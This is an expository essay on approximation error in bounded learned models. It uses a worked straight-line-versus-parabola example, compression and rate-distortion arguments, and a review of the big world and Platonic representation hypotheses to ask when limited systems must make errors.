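# Whether bounded learned models can eliminate their own approximation error

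## What approximation error is and what eliminating it would mean

Approximation error is the part of a predictor's error that comes from limits on what the predictor can represent. In mathematics, where the term originated, it measures how far a simple function is from the complicated one it replaces. In machine learning, it applies to learned models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on stored numbers (parameters) that training adjusts to fit examples. Rain-forecasting models and chatbots are far smaller than what they describe, and people often conclude that some of their error can never be eliminated. Whether that is right for a given model depends on which error is meant and what the model is allowed to use.

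A bounded model has a fixed limit on the bits or parameters it stores and on the computation it uses for each answer. Its model class is the set of functions that such a model can represent within those limits, and training selects one of them. The target is the best possible prediction for each input, given the information in that input. When outcomes are numbers and predictions are scored by squared error, the target is the average outcome among cases with that input, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls the Bayes predictor. Approximation error is the gap between the target and the best member of the model class. Statisticians call a class misspecified if it does not contain the target.

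Eliminating approximation error means having a model class that contains the target or comes arbitrarily close to it. Predictions could still be wrong, because two cases with the same input can have different outcomes.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the classical theorems showing that, under suitable conditions, even a shallow network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any precision. But greater precision may require a larger network. A bounded model has a fixed size, and the theorems don't establish how closely a network of that size can approximate a given function.

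### Four sources of prediction error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a trained model's error by comparing predictors in sequence. Start with the target itself. It still has some error because of noise, which is variation in outcomes that the given inputs do not determine (other names are Bayes error and irreducible error). Now replace the target with the best member of the model class: the increase in average error is the approximation error. Training cannot find that member directly, because it has only a finite sample to work from, so replace it with the member that fits the sample best. The further increase is the estimation error. Finally, the training procedure may stop before it reaches the best fit, and the change this causes is the optimisation error. Each part is the difference between neighbours in the sequence, so the parts add up exactly:

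average error = noise + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Other writers use the same terms slightly differently. Jiao and colleagues define statistical error as the largest gap, across the whole model class, between a model's error on the sample and its error in general. The sum of their error terms is therefore an upper bound on the trained model's error and can be well above it.

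A larger model class usually has a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error, and more data lowers the estimation error. Stopping the fit early raises the optimisation error, but the time saved can be used to process more examples. Bottou and Bousquet show that this can give a lower total error when training time is limited. They study a limit on training time, whereas a limit on the computation for each answer removes from the model class every function that takes too long to evaluate, so its effect appears as approximation error.

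Textbooks often present another split, into bias and variance. Bias differs from approximation error, though readers tend to equate the two. It measures how far the average prediction of models trained on many different samples is from the target, and that average may differ from the prediction of the best model in the class. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the two splits as similar but not the same, and Brown and Ali (2024) examine the difference in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*.

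### The straight-line example

To illustrate all four parts with numbers, suppose the inputs x are uniform on 0 to 1, each outcome is x² plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model is a straight line. The target is the parabola x², which no straight line matches.

The best line has a slope equal to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the average point, where x is 1/2 and the outcome is 1/3, so the line is x − 1/6. Subtracting it from x² gives an error of x² − x + 1/6 at each input. The line is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle. The approximation error is the average squared error over the whole range, which is 1/180, or about 0.0056. It would be the same without noise.

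*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) divides the gap between an outcome and the best line in the same way, into "nonlinearity" (the miss just calculated) and noise. It also gives a formula for how much fitted lines vary from sample to sample. Applied here to 100 data points, the formula gives an estimation error of about (0.02 + 1/70)/100, or 0.0003. The 0.02 is the noise variance counted once for each of the two fitted numbers. The 1/70 comes from the curve, because a sample that happens to contain many high values of x gives a steeper line than one with many low values. Fitted lines therefore differ between samples even when the outcomes contain no noise, as *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows.

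| Part of the error | Mean squared error | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0100 | Recording more about each case |
| Approximation error | 0.0056 | A model class that includes curves |
| Estimation error | 0.0003 | More than 100 data points |
| Optimisation error | 0 | Nothing to lower: a formula gives the exact best fit |
| Total | 0.0159 | |

With 10,000 data points, the estimation error falls to about 0.000003 and the approximation error stays the same. Adding a third stored number, a coefficient for x², brings the parabola into the class and reduces the approximation error to zero. With the original, smaller sample, the estimation error is still about 0.0003. It is slightly lower than before because the curve no longer shifts the fit from sample to sample, so the usual rule that a larger class has a larger estimation error has exceptions.

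A model's approximation error also depends on which inputs occur, so one cannot state the error without specifying the inputs. If x ran only from 0 to 0.5, the best line would be x/2 − 1/24 and the approximation error would be 1/2880, a sixteenth of what it was. Berk and colleagues stress that when the class is misspecified, the best line changes with the distribution of the inputs.

### Irreducible relative to what?

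In the straight-line example, the noise of 0.01 is irreducible as long as x is the only input. If the scatter came from unrecorded changes in room temperature, recording the temperature and using it as a second input would give a new target with no noise, although nothing else in the world would have changed. The 0.0056 is irreducible in a different sense, because it remains as long as the model is a straight line. A fixed limit on computing time can also make error irreducible. The position of a decimal digit of pi fully determines the digit, so there is no noise. Yet as far as anyone knows, a model with only a few steps of computation per answer can do no better than guess very distant digits.

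Much of the literature calls the two sides of this division aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that writers treat as inherent randomness, and epistemic uncertainty is the part due to not knowing something that one could in principle learn. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss to show how the boundary moves. The uncertainty counts as aleatoric until one knows the physical state of the coin, and then the same uncertainty is epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part.

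Approximation error has no agreed place in this scheme. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider almost the same case as above, a linear model for quadratic data, and find that researchers define aleatoric uncertainty in two ways. Some define it as the error that the best model in the chosen class would still make with unlimited data, which is 0.0156 in the straight-line example. Others count only the error that no model could avoid given the inputs, which is 0.01. The definition matters because a practitioner who calls the extra 0.0056 aleatoric may never try a curve. Measurement doesn't settle the matter either, since Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the estimators were hardly measuring different things. The four-part split is safer for judging a particular model because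 the definition of each part specifies what is fixed.

Calling uncertainty "reducible with more data" is incomplete without specifying which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places, A and B, and a hidden coin that has landed heads or tails. All the training data comes from A, where the labels are unrelated coin flips, but the model must predict the label at B, which is the state of the hidden coin. A million more examples from A would not reduce the uncertainty about B, while a single example from B would remove it. The uncertainty is not noise, because the hidden coin determines the label, and a larger model would not reduce it. If one training example in 10,000 comes from B, the uncertainty eventually shrinks, but a sample much smaller than 10,000 barely reduces it. Young concludes that reducibility is a property of the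 uncertainty together with the data one can collect.

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, go further and argue that nobody can establish that an outcome, such as the course of a person's life, is inherently unpredictable. They separate inherent randomness from three removable sources of error: poor measurement of the inputs, poor measurement of the outcome, and a model that falls short of the true relationship. They argue that nobody can know all three are gone, because nobody can list the information people may one day collect or the methods they may one day have. Difficulty in predicting life outcomes from today's surveys therefore doesn't show that predictions from better data would also fail.

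The argument is sound for open systems of that kind, but it shows less than the word "unknowable" suggests. Noise relative to a given set of inputs is often measurable. In the straight-line example, one could collect many outcomes at x = 0.5 and compute their spread, which would be near 0.1 whatever model one used. But no such measurement can rule out that a further input would explain the spread. Physics may supply a firmer limit. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that the boundary depends on the model for many practical sources of uncertainty, but separates these from randomness built into the fundamental theory. Even then, the case that this randomness is irreducible is only as strong as the case for the theory.

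### Three claims about the error that remains

Discussions of unavoidable error conflate three claims of very different strength: that some error remains on at least one question, that some error remains on every question, and that the model cannot reduce its error at all.

An approximation error above zero proves only that some error remains on some input. The best line in the example equals the target exactly where it crosses the parabola, at x ≈ 0.21 and x ≈ 0.79. For any single input, some straight line gets the target right, but no line gets it right for all inputs.

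The line x − 1/6 matches the parabola at only two points, but an error in its value need not produce a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about the parabola. For example, the parabola is above 1/4 when x is above 1/2. Testing whether the line is above 1/4 gives the wrong answer only for x between 5/12 and 1/2, a twelfth of all inputs. Testing whether the line is above 1/3 instead always gives the right answer, even though the line is a misspecified model of the parabola.

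As for the claim that the model cannot reduce its error at all, it holds in one narrow sense: the best line cannot lower its average squared error while it remains a line. Most trained models are not the best members of their class, and they can still improve with more data or longer training. Even the best line leaves a choice about where the error falls. Switching to x/2 − 1/24 cuts the mean squared miss on the lower half of the range from 0.0056 to 0.0003, at the price of raising it over the whole range to 0.042. That is a good exchange for someone who mostly asks about small values of x. (Declining to answer, or attaching a probability, can make an error less costly without changing the approximation error.)

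Published statements on this point are easy to misread. Kirchhof and colleagues open by saying that wrong outputs from language models "can never be fully prevented". Taken literally, this means that some error remains on some question. A model could still answer any particular question correctly, and error rates could still fall every year. Buja and colleagues quote the statistician David Cox: "it does not seem helpful just to say that all models are wrong." It is more useful to know where they are wrong and by how much.

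### What counts as the model's own

Whether a model can eliminate "its own" error also depends on what counts as part of the model. If the model is only its parameters and whatever it can compute from them, then in the straight-line example it has only a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1/6 to work from. Nothing about the target parabola can be inferred from these two numbers, because the same line would have no approximation error if the target were x − 1/6.

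If the model has a record of past outcomes, its error becomes visible. Near x = 0 the residuals (outcome minus prediction) average about +0.17, and near x = 0.5 they average about −0.08. They have to be examined by region because over the whole range they average zero and have no correlation with x. Berk and colleagues show that this is true of every best-fitting line with an intercept, however curved the target. The record alone does not correct the line, because fitting a straight line to the same outcomes again gives the same line.

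The repair requires adding a part, such as the coefficient for x², which removes the error of 1/180. We can fairly say that the system has eliminated its approximation error, provided we add that it is now larger than the system that had the error. Language models routinely acquire such parts. Kirchhof and colleagues describe models that retrieve documents when they lack knowledge and ask the user clarifying questions. Retrieved documents extend what the system stores, while the user's reply to a clarifying question adds information to the input and so reduces what was noise relative to the original wording. In both cases, the limits that matter are those of the whole system, including its documents, the user's replies and the computation it uses to process them.

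## Does a limited system have to get something wrong?

In the straight-line example, storing one extra number removed all of the approximation error. Many people doubt that any such addition could be enough for a system that has to model the world, since the system is a small part of that world. Their argument is about compression.

1. The system is part of the world and has fewer possible internal states than the world has.
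2. At least two different states of the world must therefore occur with the same internal state of the system.
3. The system's answers depend only on its internal state, so it gives the same answers in both cases.
4. The two states of the world differ in some respect. On a question about that respect, the system is wrong in at least one of the two cases.
5. So every answer the system gives about the world is at least slightly wrong.

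With some repairs, steps 1 to 4 show that a limited system cannot answer every question correctly. Step 5 does not follow from them, though it is often what people mean when they call error unavoidable.

### Maps and models

Alfred Korzybski, the founder of general semantics, made the slogan "the map is not the territory" famous in *Science and Sanity* (1933). He added that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. The London Underground map, for example, shows the stations in the right order but badly distorts the distances between them. A passenger can use it to count the stops to a destination, but a visitor who uses it to judge the length of a walk may get it wrong. A difference between a map and its territory is therefore not an error in itself, but it becomes one when somebody asks about a feature that the map distorts.

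The statistician George Box wrote in the 1970s that all models are wrong, and later added that some are useful. One of his examples was the ideal gas law, which is not exactly true of any real gas. The law is inexact because it treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, not because its formula is short. Box's remark is a generalisation from scientific practice and good advice, but it does not prove that a model of limited size must be wrong.

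### Is the system too small?

In *The World and the Individual* (1899), the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the soil of England. The map would have to show itself, including the smaller map within it, and so on without end. Royce used it to illustrate an infinite system that contains a complete image of itself. Mathematics allows such systems, because one can pair the points of a small square one-to-one with the points of a large one. The endless nesting becomes impossible only if the map has a smallest legible mark, as it does on paper or in computer memory.

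*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, and includes a finite version of Royce's point. An agent that modelled its environment in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail. The self-model would be as big as the whole agent and leave no room for anything else.

Step 1 is therefore usually safe for a bounded model. Whether it holds depends on how many different states the world could be in, and physical size is a poor guide to that number. In Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world on an infinite grid, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. Suppose the grid is empty except for a glider, a five-cell pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A device outside the grid that stores the glider's starting position can calculate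 where the glider will be after four million steps (a million cells away), and therefore the state of every cell. The tiny device can predict the infinite grid exactly because the rule and the starting position leave only one possibility.

Demski and Garrabrant similarly concede that an agent smaller than the world it lives in could still have the right model of that world, if it knew the true physics and the initial conditions. Its difficulty would then be working out the consequences, because it would be short of computing time rather than storage.

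### Does the same internal state force a wrong answer?

Step 3 needs to account for the inputs a system receives. A traveller with an outdated map can still read a street sign. If "internal state" covers only what the system has stored, the step is false, because two situations that the system's memory does not distinguish may supply different inputs. If it also covers the current input, the step is true, but steps 1 and 2 must then count the inputs too. The test for a particular question is therefore whether the stored information and the input together are enough to answer it.

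Step 4 assumes that the system always answers. A system that replies "I don't know" has failed to answer, but it has not said anything false. Guessing does not avoid error. If the right answer is yes in one case and no in the other, a system that answers yes with the same probability in both is right half the time on average.

### One bit of memory and no errors

The main counterexample to step 5 is a machine that reads a string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even (the parity of the string). It needs only one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the machine reads a 1, so the bit is 1 exactly when the count so far is odd. The machine gives the right answer for a string of any length, even though it keeps only one bit of information about what it read. After 1,000 digits, it could have read any of 2^1000 strings, half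 of which leave the bit at 0, so it has discarded 999 of the 1,000 bits it read.

The compression argument also applies to this machine. The strings 0000 and 0110 both leave the bit at 0, so when asked for the second digit, the machine must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them. On random strings it gets the second digit right half the time, no better than a machine without memory. On some other questions it does better than chance but still makes mistakes. For example, it can use the bit to guess whether a random three-digit string has more ones or zeros, and it will be right three times in four.

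A summary answers a question without error exactly when all the states it merges have the same right answer. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, so there are 2^8, or 256, different yes-or-no questions about them, if questions with the same answer for every string count as one. The parity bit is enough to answer four of these: whether the number of ones is odd, whether it is even, and the two trivial questions whose answer is always yes or always no. The share is far smaller for longer strings.

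This need not be discouraging, because people don't draw their questions at random from the complete list, and engineers usually choose what a system stores with particular questions in mind. The argument proves that a limited system fails on some questions, but it doesn't show whether any particular question is one of them.

### Lossy about the world, exact for a purpose

Statisticians have studied harmless compression since the 1920s, when Ronald Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic, a summary that, under stated assumptions, keeps all the information in the data about a particular unknown quantity. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and the tosses are independent and the bias stays the same, the number of heads contains as much information about the bias as the full record does. The count fits in 10 bits, while the record takes 1,000. But the count omits the order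 of the tosses, so it can't be used to detect whether the bias changed halfway through.

The same thing happens in the straight-line example. Fitting a line to 100 points requires only the number of points and the totals of x, y, x² and xy, where y is the outcome. These five numbers give exactly the same line as the full record, and the same is true for a million points. Someone who kept only these numbers could draw the line but could not check it or discover that the target is a parabola, because fitting a curve also requires totals such as that of x²y.

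Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), built decision theory on deliberately coarse descriptions, which he called small worlds. In his best-known example, someone making an omelette has broken five apparently good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. The description has two states, good and rotten, and omits nearly everything else, which usually does no harm for this decision. Savage knew that nobody can tell from inside a small world whether it has left out a distinction that matters. If the sixth egg is good but one of the first five was rotten, the two-state description leads to the wrong choice.

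### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learning system has to find the right model as well as store it. In Bayesian learning, a program starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and raises the probability of those that predicted the observations well. A problem is realizable if the process that generates the observations is among the hypotheses with a probability above zero. Otherwise, the set is misspecified, as defined earlier.

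Demski and Garrabrant explain that even without realizability, the program's predictions are never much worse in total than those of its best hypothesis. Suppose the loss on each prediction is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the best hypothesis had a prior probability of 1/1000, the program's total loss is at most about 10 bits more than that hypothesis's, over any number of predictions. But this guarantee doesn't limit how bad the best hypothesis is.

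They also list what can go wrong. The program's probabilities may be uncalibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be bad, it may misidentify causes, and its beliefs may oscillate forever. For an example of oscillation, suppose a coin is fair, but the program considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 or that it is 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the program gives odds of around 3^100 to 1 in favour of one of its two false hypotheses. As the tosses continue, the favoured hypothesis changes repeatedly, and the program is nearly certain most of the time.

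A program with only the hypothesis that the coin is fair would need less memory and would be exactly right, so small size doesn't make the problem unrealizable in this case. Demski and Garrabrant are concerned with the whole world, and they think the true hypothesis about it will not fit in the agent. AIXI, the standard theoretical ideal, avoids this difficulty by considering every computable environment, which makes the agent itself uncomputable and much bigger than anything it has to learn about. They argue that no comparable theory exists for an agent smaller than its world.

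### Worlds that grow with the system

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) gives a reason to doubt that computers will become large enough to eliminate approximation error. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it can neither perceive the full state of the world nor represent the best action for every state. Jeen's *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two of the reasons more computing power may not change this. Better computers come with better sensors, which produce more detailed data to model. They also run more complex agents, which are themselves part of the world. One can model a beginner at Go as playing almost at random, but modelling the program AlphaZero means reproducing its complex strategy.

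The big world hypothesis is an empirical claim about many problems, not all. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turns part of it into a theorem. The world in the paper can run any computation, and each part changes according to its immediate surroundings, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite region of that world which receives inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs. However large the region, its internal state is finite, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce.

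A machine with limited memory must make mistakes if the parity problem is changed slightly, to ask whether a string contains equally many ones and zeros. With b bits of memory, the machine has 2^b states, so among the 2^b + 1 strings containing 0 to 2^b ones and no zeros, two must leave it in the same state. If these strings have lengths i and j, with i < j, adding i zeros to the end of each balances the first but not the second. The machine gives the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong. More memory only moves the failure to longer strings. Whether finite memory is enough therefore depends on the question, since a machine can compute parity for strings of any length but can check balance only up to some length.

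Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent does worse at a particular goal, which they call interactivity, if it ever stops learning. In the version they test, an agent's interactivity is how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors compared with a copy that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops scores zero by definition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every limited system must keep learning, and the parity machine is an example of one that never needs to.

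Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, uses Savage's terms but defines a world's size relative to the learner. The world is in one of N possible states. In each round a decision maker guesses which one, then receives a noisy signal. With unlimited memory, the guesses would eventually always be right. Leung's decision maker has only M memory states, and the loss is the long-run penalty for wrong guesses. With two equally likely states of the world, and each signal twice as likely in the state it points to as in the other, the lowest achievable loss is 1/3 with two memory states and 1/5 with three. The loss falls roughly exponentially as M/N grows, but it never reaches zero with finite memory, because no signal rules out a state.

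As the world becomes more complex, the loss tends to zero if memory grows faster than the number of states. If memory grows only in proportion, or more slowly, the loss persists, and when no small group of states holds much of the probability, the share of wrong guesses approaches 100%. This is true even if there are always a thousand memory states for each state of the world, because the number of rival states keeps growing while the memory for each does not. If one state has a prior probability of one half and the rest share the remainder equally, the loss tends to one half, because the decision maker can learn to recognise only a vanishing fraction of the states. These results assume that the states remain distinguishable and that no signal comes close to being decisive.

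Leung also finds that a limited learner can do better by never guessing some states of the world. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three memory states, and signals are again twice as likely in the state they point to. A learner that uses one memory state for each possibility guesses right 50% of the time. A learner that never guesses the third state and uses all its memory to separate the other two can be right almost 80% of the time in those two and never in the third, an average of about 53%. By Leung's formulas, covering all three states is better only when signals are more than three times as likely in the state they point to. So a system may always be wrong in some states because its designer has made good use of its memory.

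What the learner stores also matters. A learner with 1,024 memory states that remembers only the latest signals can hold ten of them if there are two kinds of signal, but only two if there are 32 kinds. Leung's alternative stores how strongly the evidence favours the current best guess. The memory this needs does not depend on the number of kinds of signal, so high-dimensional data do not by themselves make a world big.

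### Do larger models converge on one accurate representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggest that neural networks are instead converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and comparing two lists gives a measure of how close the inputs are. They report that as vision models and language models grow, their measures of distance become more alike, even though one kind of model processes images and the other text.

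Jeen contrasts this hypothesis with Javed and Sutton's and summarises three reasons for it. Fewer functions can solve many tasks than can solve one, so models that have to solve more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best one, if it exists. Deep networks also tend towards simple functions that fit the data. Jeen leaves open which hypothesis is right.

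Even complete convergence would not establish accuracy. If a thousand people each fitted a straight line to a different, very large sample from the noisy parabola, they would all get almost exactly x − 1/6, because they used the same model class on the same kind of data. All of those lines would still miss the curve. Philosophical critics have made related points. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that the reality Huh and colleagues describe is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structures may partly reflect spurious correlations, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would examine what the representations do in tasks.

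The amount of convergence between models depends on how it is measured. One common method is to find an item's nearest neighbours in each of two models and count how many the models share. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares similarities across the whole collection at once. Raw scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from randomly shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in CKA and other global measures then largely disappeared while the trend in shared neighbours remained, meaning that larger models were more alike in which items they placed close together but not in how close they placed them.

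*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) casts doubt on the shared neighbours too. It compared vision models with language models on increasingly large collections, and the overlap fell by as much as a factor of 50. For pairs of vision models or pairs of language models, it fell by at most a factor of two. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a dog photograph may be the only other dog, so two models can agree just by having the same broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that part of the fall comes from the method, since a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection. This is a fair point about the size of the fall, but it does not obviously explain why the overlap falls so much more between vision and language models than between models of the same type.

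Some of the similarity also appears not to come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found a CKA similarity of 0.864 among untrained models with random parameters and 0.612 among trained ones. The study attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. Since CKA is one of the measures whose trend largely vanished after correction, these two results are weak evidence about whether models agree on close neighbours.

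The two hypotheses are partly compatible. Models could agree on broad categories and still make errors of detail, and in Leung's small worlds the loss tends to zero but stays above zero at every finite size. Telling the hypotheses apart would require measuring accuracy directly. If the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis is right, models with different architectures and separate training data should lose their remaining errors as they grow, including errors on rare cases and on points where the training data are misleading. If they keep making the same mistakes, they have converged on something other than the truth. A high score on a fixed set of questions would not rule out the big world hypothesis, which concerns situations that keep arising outside any fixed set.

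Another test would compare a model that has stopped learning with an equally large one that keeps learning. The frozen model would lack recent facts because of missing data, not limited capacity, so a fair comparison would give both models those facts in the input. If the frozen model still did worse at every size researchers could build, the world would be big for that task in Javed and Sutton's sense. If the gap shrank towards zero as the models grew, that would be evidence against their view.

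## How much error a given size forces

The compression argument shows that a limited system gets some questions wrong, but not how many. For facts with no pattern among them, a counting argument gives the number. For curves and other regular targets, the error depends on which functions the model class contains. Nobody can yet calculate the error for language models, so researchers train models of many sizes and measure it.

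### A million facts in half a million bits

Suppose a fair coin toss decides the answer to each of a million yes-or-no questions, and a model must answer all of them using 500,000 bits of memory. The designers fix the program that reads the memory before the coin tosses, so they cannot store answers in it.

There are 2^1,000,000 possible lists of answers. The memory has 2^500,000 settings, and each setting produces one list. The chance that some setting produces the correct list is therefore at most 1 in 2^500,000.

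If some mistakes are acceptable, one setting can serve many lists. Among lists of N answers, at most 2^(N·h(d)) differ from a given list in a fraction d of places or fewer, as long as d is no more than one half. Here h is the binary entropy,

h(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d),

which rises from 0 at d = 0 to 1 at d = 1/2. A model with b bits has at most 2^b settings, which together serve at most 2^(b + N·h(d)) lists. To serve all 2^N lists, it needs

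b ≥ N(1 − h(d)).

With half a bit per fact, h(d) must be at least 1/2, so d is at least 0.11 and the model gets at least 11% of the answers wrong, or about 110,000. Almost every list forces an error rate above 10%, because reaching 10% would take about 531,000 bits, and a model with 500,000 bits can do so on at most one list in 2^31,000. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a model that randomises is a mixture of models that don't, and the same limit applies to each of those.

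Storing facts in groups uses the memory better than storing half of them and guessing the rest, which gets 25% wrong. For example, one bit can record whether most of the answers in a group of three are yes or no. A model that gives the majority answer to all three questions is wrong on average a quarter of the time. If it instead used the bit to store one answer and guessed the other two, it would be wrong a third of the time.

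A code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 does the same for groups of seven. It consists of sixteen strings of seven digits, and each of the 128 possible strings either is one of the sixteen or differs from exactly one of them in a single digit. Recording the closest of the sixteen takes four bits. One group in eight then has no mistakes and the others have one mistake in seven answers, so the error rate is 1/8. With 100,000 groups of seven and 100,000 groups of three, the model covers all the facts and uses exactly 500,000 bits.

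| Use of the 500,000 bits | Wrong answers out of a million (average) |
|---|---|
| Ignore them and guess everything | 500,000 |
| Store half the facts and guess the rest | 250,000 |
| Groups of seven and groups of three | 162,500 |
| Lower limit from counting | 110,000 |

One advantage of storing half the facts is that the model could decline to answer about the rest. With groups, any answer may be wrong.

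### Rate-distortion theory

The counting argument is a simple case of rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon set out in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source with a Fidelity Criterion* (1959). The theory gives the smallest number of bits per item (the rate) that can reproduce data with a given average error (the distortion, d). For fair coin tosses, the rate is 1 − h(d). Shannon proved that codes for long enough lists can get arbitrarily close to this limit, so no argument could raise the 11% lower bound.

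*The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) applies the theory to factual questions with K equally likely answers. If a fraction d of the answers may be wrong, the model needs at least log₂ K − h(d) − d log₂(K − 1) bits per fact, where h is the binary entropy function. If each answer is a random digit from 0 to 9, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact. With 1.6 bits per fact, at least 27.5% of the answers are wrong. A model that stores as many facts as it can and guesses the rest gets about 47% wrong.

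They also separate facts the model saw in training from facts it never saw. Suppose 200,000 of the million coin tosses were missing from the training data. The 500,000 bits then need to cover only 800,000 facts, so the lower limit on the error rate for those facts falls to about 7%. The model is wrong on half of the missing facts, so its error rate over the whole million is at least about 16%. A larger memory could remove only the errors on facts the model saw.

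The calculation leaves out the bits a model would need to store which questions it had answers to. For most real knowledge, though, it overstates the bits needed, because some facts can be worked out from others. Wang, Guo and Xu consider facts that follow from one another by known rules. If each coin toss determined ten of the million answers, there would be only 100,000 independent facts, and 500,000 bits would be more than enough. The limit therefore applies only to what remains unpredictable after a model has used every pattern it can.

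Most facts also have many more false alternatives than a yes-or-no question does. A person's birthday, for example, has 364. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that must accept the true statements on a random list and reject all others, when only a tiny share of plausible statements are true.

Suppose a model has r bits for each of n true statements and accepts all of them. If a setting of its parameters accepts a fraction f of all plausible statements, it can accept every statement in only about f^n of the possible lists of n truths. There are 2^(rn) settings, and together they must cover every list, so f is at least 2^(−r). With ten bits per fact, the model accepts about one false statement in 1,000. If these mistakes fall at random, it will accept at least one wrong birthday for about 30% of people.

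Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive the same limit and show that bits used to store general rules are unavailable for individual facts. Guo and Li also show that if a logarithmic penalty scores the model's confidence, the best use of limited memory is to give the same high confidence to every true statement and some false ones, and no confidence to the rest. A model short of memory would then make confident mistakes instead of becoming vague. The result assumes random facts and optimal use of memory, and trained models meet neither condition exactly.

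### Straight pieces and a parabola

The target x² in the straight-line example is nothing like a list of coin tosses, because a short formula gives every value. The best single line had an approximation error of 1/180. Now divide the range from 0 to 1 into k equal parts and use the best straight line in each. Within a part of width 1/k, the parabola departs from a straight line by 1/k² as much as it does over the whole range, so the mean squared error is 1/(180k⁴). (The pieces join up, because each is 1/(6k²) below the parabola at both ends.)

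Two pieces reduce the error from 0.0056 to 0.00035, and ten reduce it to 0.0000006, but no number of pieces makes it zero. Adding the single feature x² to the original line makes the error exactly zero with three stored numbers. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine the approximation error, even for one fixed target. The error depends on whether the class contains the target, and a small class may contain it when a much larger one does not.

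The three numbers fit the target exactly, partly because they are easy to store. If the target were πx², a finite memory could hold only a rounded value of π, and some error would remain. But each further bit of π would cut the squared error to about a quarter, which takes far less memory than getting the same reduction by adding pieces.

The comparison matters for neural networks because many of them are made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network can only produce functions made of straight pieces, so it never equals a parabola over a whole interval. *Error Bounds for Approximations with Deep ReLU Networks* (Yarotsky, 2017) approximates x² with a network in which each extra layer of a few units doubles the number of pieces, which divides the squared error by 16. A network with only one layer of units would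 have to double in width to do the same.

### What universal approximation promises

George Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989) gave an early proof that shallow networks of units with an S-shaped response can approximate any continuous function. Kurt Hornik's *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (1991) extended the result to any response that is continuous, bounded and not constant.

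These theorems show that for every tolerance there is a network that meets it, but the network can depend on the tolerance. A single network that met every tolerance would have to be exact. The same is true of broken lines. Three pieces bring the mean squared error for the parabola below 0.0001 and 28 pieces bring it below 0.00000001, but smaller tolerances need still more pieces. A quadratic with three coefficients meets every tolerance because it can match the parabola exactly.

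Yuan and Liu (2026) draw the same distinction for experiments in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, where they ask when measurements can reveal the law that governs a physical system. Suppose that for any two different candidate laws, some permitted experiment can tell them apart. Then, under mild conditions, for every tolerance there is a finite set of experiments that recovers the true law to within that tolerance, but a smaller tolerance may require a different set.

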